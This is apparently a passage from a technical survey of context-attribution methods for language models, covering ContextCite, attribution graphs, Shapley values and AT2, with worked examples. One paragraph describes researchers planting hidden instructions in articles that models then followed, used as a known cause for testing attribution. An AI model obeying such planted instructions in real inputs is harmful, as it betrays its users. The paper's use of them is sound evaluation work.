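Finally, DecompX passes the parts through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative score for every class. The scores for a class sum to the model's own score for that class. On the sentiment task, Modarressi and colleagues masked growing shares of the highest-ranked tokens in BERT's input. Average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX's ranking, compared with 67.1% with GlobEnc's and 64.5% with integrated gradients, a standard gradient method. A larger fall means the masked tokens mattered more to the model's predictions. Leaving out the classifier hurt the method most, while leaving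 out the biases made little difference. Even without the feedforward networks and biases, carrying vectors through the layers worked better than applying rollout to their lengths.

The method takes the attention weights as given, so even an exact sum doesn't fully account for cause and effect. If a word affects the output by directing attention to other words, the method credits those other words instead. In the SNLI classifier that Vashishth and colleagues tested, the second sentence could affect the answer only through the weights, so this kind of decomposition would give that sentence a score of zero, apart from any share of the biases.

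DecompX's published tests cover English classification with BERT and RoBERTa, not text generation. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) uses GlobEnc and DecompX with larger language models, but it computes the scores on a small BERT model and then deletes the lowest-ranked words from the larger model's prompt. Deleting 20% of the words lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy on a classification task only slightly, from 94.9% to 94.2% with GlobEnc and 93.6% with DecompX. On mathematical reasoning, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 50.0% with GlobEnc and 65.2% with DecompX, so Llama evidently sometimes needs words that a BERT classifier can do without.

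### Influence through the model's own reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the prompt can also influence the answer through that reasoning. Suppose a prompt gives the price of a ticket and the number of passengers. The model first writes "The total is 240 euros" and then uses that total to calculate each person's share. Deleting the ticket price from the prompt but leaving the reasoning in place may show almost no effect on the answer, because the total is still in the context.

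Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that many methods for explaining generated text score every earlier token's direct effect on the answer, then discard the scores of tokens the model wrote itself. Their method, released in December 2025, keeps those scores and uses them to trace influence back to the prompt.

The method can use any existing way of scoring direct effects. It scores the effect of everything earlier on each generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and divides by the total so that the scores for each sentence sum to 1. The results form a matrix A, in which each row belongs to one sentence. The rows for the prompt contain only zeros, because the method doesn't explain the prompt. The total influence along paths of every length is

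Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

In the ticket example, suppose the reasoning sentence gets 0.8 of its influence from the ticket price and 0.2 from the number of passengers. The answer gets 0.9 from the reasoning and 0.1 directly from the number of passengers. A direct method that discards the reasoning would assign 0 to the price and 0.1 to the number of passengers. The graph assigns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the price and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to the number of passengers.

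Walker and Ewetz tested this on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics questions, then counted how many relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the influence. The graph improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons. When the underlying method was sentence deletion, the graph raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 0.19 to 0.44. But this test assumes that a model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may be false. In a separate test, they deleted prompt sentences one after another, and in all the comparisons they report, the graph's order reduced the probability of the original output faster than the direct order did.

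The graph simplifies the model's computation in two ways. It sets negative scores to zero, which ignores cases where one sentence makes a later one less likely. It also makes each row sum to 1, which attributes every sentence entirely to the context. Even if the model had learned the answer in training and barely used the prompt, the prompt sentences would still receive a total influence of 1. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results considerably worse, and they describe the graph as an abstraction, not a model of the internal computation.

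*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a related method, for models that also process images, that gives intermediate tokens their own scores. A token's score is the influence it passes on multiplied by one plus the influence it receives, so a reasoning token that many paths go through gets a high score.

### Conversations and missing steps

The same problem occurs in long conversations, where a model repeats and summarises earlier information. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full insurance refund. Direct attribution points mainly to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The paper's method traces the promise to an earlier message in which the assistant decided that the customer was eligible. It then traces that message in the same way, and continues until it reaches something the user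 or the system wrote.

On two collections of conversations with annotated sources, direct attribution found 11–38% of the original sources and repeated tracing found 82–94%. The annotations, which language models produced with some human checking, record where information came from, which isn't necessarily what the model relied on. For one of the collections, the researchers computed the attributions with different models from the one that had written the conversations.

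*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the links between reasoning steps by removing one sentence of the prompt or reasoning at a time and recording how the average log probability of each later sentence changes. A linear model converts these changes into scores. The method needs about one run of the model per sentence, because each run gives the probabilities of all the sentences that follow.

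When they remove a step, however, they leave the later steps as the model originally wrote them. If a later step repeats the missing result, the answer may remain just as probable. The experiment therefore measures how much the model needs that step to continue this particular text, not what it would have written without that step. To find that out, researchers have to have the model write the rest again many times, because the continuations vary by chance. Wei and colleagues avoid this because it takes far more computation.

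## How can a measure of reliance on context be tested?

Attention weights, gradients and paths traced through the layers can each point to a different sentence as the reason for a model's answer. With ordinary texts, there is no independent record of which sentence the model relied on. Researchers therefore test these measures mainly by intervention. They remove passages from the context, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the measure predicted.

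By this standard, a model relies on a passage if the passage helps cause its output, whether or not the passage supports that output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call attribution contributive if it finds the passages that led a model to write a statement, and corroborative if it finds passages that back the statement up. If a model misreads a train timetable and states the wrong departure time, nothing in the timetable supports the statement, but the misread line caused it. Like the other methods in this section, theirs scores the parts of one context for one output, whereas susceptibility scores measure how much the answer to a question varies across many contexts.

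### Scores based on removal

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out score. For a response r and a context C, the score of part i is

LOO(i) = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without i)

Researchers can remove one part of the context at a time, such as a word, a sentence or a whole document, while keeping the response fixed. The score for each part shows how much less likely the model would have been to write the same words without it. Scoring every sentence in a context of 100 sentences takes 100 extra runs of the model.

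Two further scores can evaluate any attribution method. One is the top-k drop, which is the fall in the response's log probability after researchers remove the k parts that the method ranked highest. A larger drop means the method found more influential parts. For k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores, because they identify the single part whose removal lowers the log probability most.

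The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores, not only the highest. Researchers remove many random sets of parts from the context, and for each set they add up the scores of the parts that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities the model gives the response after each removal. Suppose a method gives three passages scores of 3, 1 and 0. Removing the first leaves a sum of 1, and removing the second leaves a sum of 3, so the response should be less likely in the first case. An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the removals in the same order as the probabilities do.

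These scores use only the probability of the response the model wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the model's whole predicted distribution with and without a sentence. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and removing one sentence lowers this to 0.1. The leave-one-out score is the fall in log probability, 2.20 nats, and the divergence is 0.37 nats. If removing the sentence had raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the leave-one-out score would be −2.20, but the divergence would still be 0.37. The divergence shows that the sentence mattered, but not whether it made "yes" more or less likely. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy and less computation than earlier methods on three question-answering benchmarks.

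### Predicting many removals from a few

ContextCite estimates the scores of all sentences together, usually from 32 runs:

1. Split the context into sentences and remove each one with probability one half. Repeat this 32 times.
2. Run the model on each shortened context and record the probability p of the original response. Convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a sum of scores can take any value and a probability can't.
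3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty (called LASSO) that pushes most of its weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

In one of the paper's examples, the context has 98 sentences, and 32 runs would normally be too few to find 98 weights. With the penalty, 32 runs can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

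Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out scores, gradients, attention and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi.

Researchers can also test a measure by planting an instruction in the context, because they then know what caused the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles and selected cases where the model followed them. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90 of 91 cases with Llama, and in 90% and 85% of cases on two much smaller sets with Phi. It may have been right in at least one of the cases counted as failures. The planted text in that case was meant to make Phi refuse to summarise an article,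 but ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester's death by self-immolation. Phi also refused when the planted text was absent, so the sentence probably was the cause.

ContextCite can also miss a source's influence when it passes through the model's own earlier sentences. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the source that gave the birth year may get a score near zero for the stated age.

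### When the context states a fact twice

Suppose a context states a fact twice, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if at least one copy is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting one copy doesn't change this probability, so each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0, measured here as a difference in probability for simplicity. The two scores sum to 0, which would suggest that the fact has no influence, but deleting both copies lowers the probability by 0.8.

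Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the parts. Each part's value is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the parts, one at a time, to an empty context. The copy added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4.

The next table adds a case in which the model needs two different facts to find the answer.

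| | Same fact stated twice | Two facts, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both passages | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with one passage | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Effect of adding one to an empty context | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting one passage and keeping everything else, which is what an editor needs to know when shortening a prompt. A Shapley value gives a passage's fair share of the total effect. This suits someone dividing a payment between sources, but it doesn't predict the effect of any single deletion. No deletion in the table changes the probability by 0.4, and the Shapley values are the same whether the passages repeat each other or depend on each other. Neither score shows which copy the model read.

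ContextCite's scores are close to Shapley values here. ContextCite removes each part half the time, so a copy's weight is its average effect with and without the other copy. With two copies, a linear model fitted to the probabilities would also give each copy 0.4. With three, it would give each 0.2, because a copy matters only in the quarter of cases where both others are missing. The Shapley value would be 0.27.

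The linear model fits this case badly. When it is fitted to the log-odds without a penalty, it predicts probabilities of 0.96 with both copies, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, while the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to become unreliable when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit and checking whether the linear model predicts their effects.

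The ContextCite paper also tests Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar linear model but weights the removals so that the result estimates Shapley values. ContextCite, which weights all removals equally, found passages with a larger top-k drop, especially with few runs. The top-k drop measures only the effect of deletion, so this result doesn't mean that ContextCite's scores are better estimates of a passage's fair share.

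Redundancy affects the evaluation scores too. In the example with two copies, the top-1 drop is zero even for a perfect method, while the top-2 drop is 2.20 nats if the method ranks both copies above everything else. Leave-one-out scores can't reliably rank the copies first, because they give them the same score as an irrelevant passage. A method that scored each copy 0.4 would have an LDS of 0.82 if all four combinations of keeping or removing the copies were equally common.

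The same pattern appears in real contexts. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave Qwen3-32B cybersecurity questions with six passages each. They ranked the passages with TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out scores with a search through the context. Keeping only the top three passages preserved the full accuracy gain from the context. Removing those three lost only 44% of that gain, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information.

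### Conditional mutual information

RISE, a method from *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, measures what each part adds to the others. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines the score of part Cᵢ as

I(Cᵢ; T | all other parts)

where T is the model's output. This is a conditional mutual information, so it describes an average over many prompts or generation steps rather than one deletion.

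If a second copy always accompanies the first, each copy gets a score of 0, as with leave-one-out. If each copy is independently present in half the prompts, the score is positive. In the example above, the other copy is missing half the time, and in those cases the first copy provides 0.53 bits about whether the model gives the right answer, so the average is 0.27 bits. The score therefore depends on which contexts the researchers sample, as susceptibility does.

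According to the RISE paper, a method fails if it divides a fact's score between copies of the fact, or counts the fact twice, while the model's output stays the same. Shapley values fail this test, although they are designed to divide the effect. The paper also warns that a removal method that scores the user's question along with the evidence may give the question nearly all the influence, because removing the question makes almost any answer much less likely.

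RISE uses stored internal vectors and predictions instead of rerunning the model for each part of the prompt. This takes little compute, but it measures a statistical association rather than the effect of removing a part. Two parts that tend to occur in the same kinds of prompt could be hard to separate. Mutual information between long vectors is also difficult to estimate from a limited sample.

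### What should replace the removed text?

ContextCite deletes a sentence and joins the text on either side, which can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. A drop in the response's probability could come from the missing fact about Charlie or from the false statement that John visits San Francisco.

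Replacing the removed tokens with filler keeps the remaining words in their positions, but a row of padding tokens may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Blocking all attention to the removed tokens also keeps the positions and adds no strange symbols, but the model has probably not learned to handle such gaps either. Retraining on ablated text would make these inputs familiar, but the result would describe a different model.

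The strict definition of mutual information requires an average over what might have stood in the gap. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compute this average for single tokens. Their score is

A = log p(r | prompt) − log Σ B(t) · p(r | prompt with t in that position)

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and B(t) is the probability of t given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only forwards, so they obtain B(t) from Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of t after the preceding tokens by the probability of the following prompt tokens after t, then divide by the total for all candidates. The score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the response, given the rest of the prompt and according to the model.

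This score can differ greatly from the effect of deleting the token. Suppose a response has probability 0.9 with the original token and 0.1 with any other token or with a gap. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 98% certain, the average in the formula is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, and the score is only 0.02 nats. Deleting the token lowers the log probability by 2.20 nats. The score is small because the rest of the prompt makes the token easy to predict, even though the response is much less likely without it. In a text that states a fact twice, each copy makes the other easier to predict, so this score would tend to be low for both.

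A negative score means that other plausible tokens would have made the response more likely. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer to a question introduced by the label "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, and one of the more likely alternatives was the ending of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently.

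The tests covered eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters, and seven prompts. Computing the exact sum requires the probability of the response with each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, put in each position in the prompt. Extending the sum to whole sentences would require sampling, because there are too many possible sentences to list.

### Reducing the number of model runs

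Computing leave-one-out scores for every token of a long document may take thousands of model runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the scores with less computation by using a smaller model as a stand-in, and by scoring large blocks of text first and then only the parts of the most important blocks. The approximations are somewhat less accurate, and smaller stand-ins produce scores that match the original model's less closely.

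In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, gave the first part of this trade-off a mathematical guarantee. They assign each token a number wᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which scales down the attention that every head can give it. Let φ(w) be the log probability of the response. The value of φ with only token i removed is

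φ(0) + ∂ᵢφ + ½∂ᵢ²φ + …

where the derivatives show how φ changes as wᵢ starts to rise from 0. A single backward pass through the network gives the first derivatives for all tokens together. The second derivatives form a matrix H with n² entries for n tokens, but a leave-one-out value needs only the entry Hᵢᵢ.

A random vector makes it possible to estimate these entries without computing the whole matrix. Let each entry of a vector g be +1 or −1 at random. Then

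gᵢ(Hg)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢ + the sum of gᵢgⱼHᵢⱼ over all other tokens j

The products gᵢgⱼ are +1 and −1 equally often, so the unwanted terms average to zero over many random vectors. Software can compute Hg directly, with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers, which make the same idea work for higher derivatives too. They then compute exact values for the few tokens whose estimates seem least reliable.

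To keep every error below a fixed multiple of ε with 99% probability, the algorithm needs a number of model calls proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. For ε = 0.01 this expression is about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. The theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm using the same kind of call can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

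The guarantee holds only if the higher derivatives shrink quickly enough, which they call stability. They checked this on one prompt, in which Llama-3.2-1B had to find the answer in one of 12 short passages. They computed the exact score for the passage containing the answer and estimated the scores for the rest, and the terms shrank over the first four orders. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that removing the 12 passages one at a time may be faster than their method. Even a perfect estimate has the limits of leave-one-out scores, so two copies of a fact would each still score 0.

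### Can attention weights predict the effect of removal?

Average attention predicted removals well for one of ContextCite's models and badly for the other. An average gives every head the same say, including heads that attend mostly to a sink or to the previous token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives part i the score

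score(i) = Σ θ_h a_h(i)

where the sum runs over every head h in every layer. The quantity a_h(i) is the total attention weight that head h gives to the tokens of part i, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θ_h is a single learned number, the same for every text.

To find the coefficients, the researchers ran the model on 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, for 64,000 runs in total. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the changes in probability. Scoring a new response then requires no removals, because the scores use attention weights the model has already computed. If the software hasn't saved those weights, recalculating the relevant ones takes less than half as long as one run.

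Tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 400 examples from each of several datasets. AT2 had a larger top-5 drop and a higher LDS than average attention or gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate ContextCite model to each example with many removals, even for Phi, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself.

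This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which parts of a context matter, and that much of the earlier failure came from averaging over heads. In one example, Phi answered a question about the distances of three field goals. A head in layer 19 attended mainly to the three distances, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. The token with the highest average attention seemed arbitrary.

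The result doesn't make a raw attention heat map reliable, because AT2's coefficients come from thousands of removals. During training, AT2 also removes a part by blocking attention to its tokens, so the effect it learns to predict is closely tied to attention. A part's score depends only on the attention it receives, with no term for interactions between parts. If a head attends to both copies of a repeated fact, both can get high scores, although removing either one alone would change nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another problem. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words relevant to both, whichever one it then writes.

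AT2's scores were also useful for shortening contexts. Answering each HotpotQA question requires information from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asking the question again improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by ContextCite scores from 32 runs.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. For each piece of text and each region of the image, the method records each head's average attention, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A learned estimator uses these numbers to predict how much removing the region would matter. The estimator learns only from cases the model answered correctly, so it may be worse at explaining mistakes.

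### Tests with a known source

AT2 and ContextCite both learn from the effects of removing parts of the context, and the usual evaluation scores also measure those effects. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that doesn't depend on removal. Like earlier tests of context against memory, it uses passages that contradict what the model learned in training, so the answer shows whether the model used the passage or its memory. In one passage, for instance, the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara.

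They used four datasets of such facts and five models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some prompts contained one passage, which either contradicted the model's memory or was irrelevant. Others contained two passages, where either both contradicted the model's memory or one did and the other was irrelevant.

They compared four ways to highlight important tokens:

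- Feature ablation replaces each token with padding and records the change in the answer's score.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from an input of pure padding to the real input.
- The attention method shows the weights of the most influential head in the last layer.
- MechLight, their own method, searches all layers for the head that most favors the model's answer over a rival answer, then shows that head's attention weights.

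The table gives medians or averages, over models and datasets, for passages that contradict the model's memory. The first two columns show the share of uncertainty about the answer's source that the five highest scores removed. The last two show how highly each method ranked the answer token, where 1 means always first and 0.5 means roughly second place.

| Method | Context or memory? | Which of two passages? | Answer token, one passage | Answer token, two passages |
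|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | varied widely |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | low | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention, last layer | about 9% | low | 0.147 | 0.162 |

Sun and colleagues rank MechLight first overall and feature ablation second, though ablation's results varied greatly between models and datasets. Integrated gradients often found the answer token but revealed little about whether the model had used the passage. Last-layer attention did badly at both tasks. Sun and colleagues note with surprise that integrated gradients and last-layer attention had scored well on removal-based tests of faithfulness, so a method that does well on one kind of test may do badly on the other.

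MechLight and the attention method both display the weights of a single head, so the difference between them comes mainly from the choice of head. This agrees with AT2's results. But MechLight also uses information that the other methods don't. It receives the rival answer, and it selects a head that promotes the context's answer when the model used the context and one that promotes the remembered answer when it didn't. The choice of head therefore already depends on the source that the first test is meant to identify. Outside such a test, there may be no known rival answer.

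All four methods got worse as contexts grew longer. On ConflictQA, which has long passages, they often failed to rank the answer among the ten most important tokens. When the context contained two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to score the later one higher, while the two attention-based methods scored the earlier one higher. The pattern remained after the researchers swapped the passages, so the order mattered more than the content. Since the methods have opposite biases on the same models, at least part of the bias must come from the methods.

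The researchers also examined 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model copied an answer that the method left out of its top five tokens. The method often highlighted punctuation and common words, names near the answer, or question words such as "who". Some of these highlights may be partly right. A model needs the club's name to know which city to copy, so the name can be a cause of the answer even though the test counts only the city as correct.

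### When the model already knows the answer

Sun and colleagues had to use false statements because a model could get a true one from either its context or its training. Suppose a manual says that a command works in an old version of a program, and the model learned the same fact in training. Deleting the sentence from the manual doesn't change the model's answer, so the sentence gets a score close to zero, just as an irrelevant sentence would.

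In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents to teach them the facts. They wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and each context combined three passages from those documents with three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. They used ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to score the passages before and after fine-tuning. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a comparison of the model's internal vectors.

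The rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues compared them using a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, and two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33. The three methods based on the response's probability also gave lower scores after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's scores shifted only slightly. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, TokenShapley's rankings were the most stable of the four, but only slightly (0.43 and 0.42, compared with 0.42 and 0.39 for ContextCite). On the largest model, ContextCite's rankings were more stable than TokenShapley's (0.56 compared with 0.46).

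They conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge, reasoning that a passage should keep its score if it contributes to the answer. That is reasonable if the goal is to find which passages support the answer. But if the goal is to know what would happen without a passage, a lower score after fine-tuning is correct, because the model no longer needs the passage. Some of the change may also come from ContextCite's random sampling or from other effects of fine-tuning.

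Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the fine-tuning documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This shows that the scores can't identify knowledge the model already has, but the test was hard because it included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context. Removing either kind of passage may therefore have had little effect. The labels also indicated only where a passage came from, not whether the model used it.

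Their criticism of the evaluation scores applies more widely. The top-k drop and the LDS both measure the effect of removals, so they favor methods built on removals. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, AttriBoT's top-1 drop was 92 and ContextCite's was 45, as expected, since AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores. ContextCite, which fits random removals, had a slightly higher LDS, at 0.87 compared with 0.85. TokenShapley had a top-1 drop of only 3.5 and an LDS of only 0.12. On the cybersecurity questions, Trinh and colleagues measured how much accuracy the top three passages preserved and how much was lost without them. TokenShapley scored higher than both ContextCite and AttriBoT on this test with Qwen3-8B.
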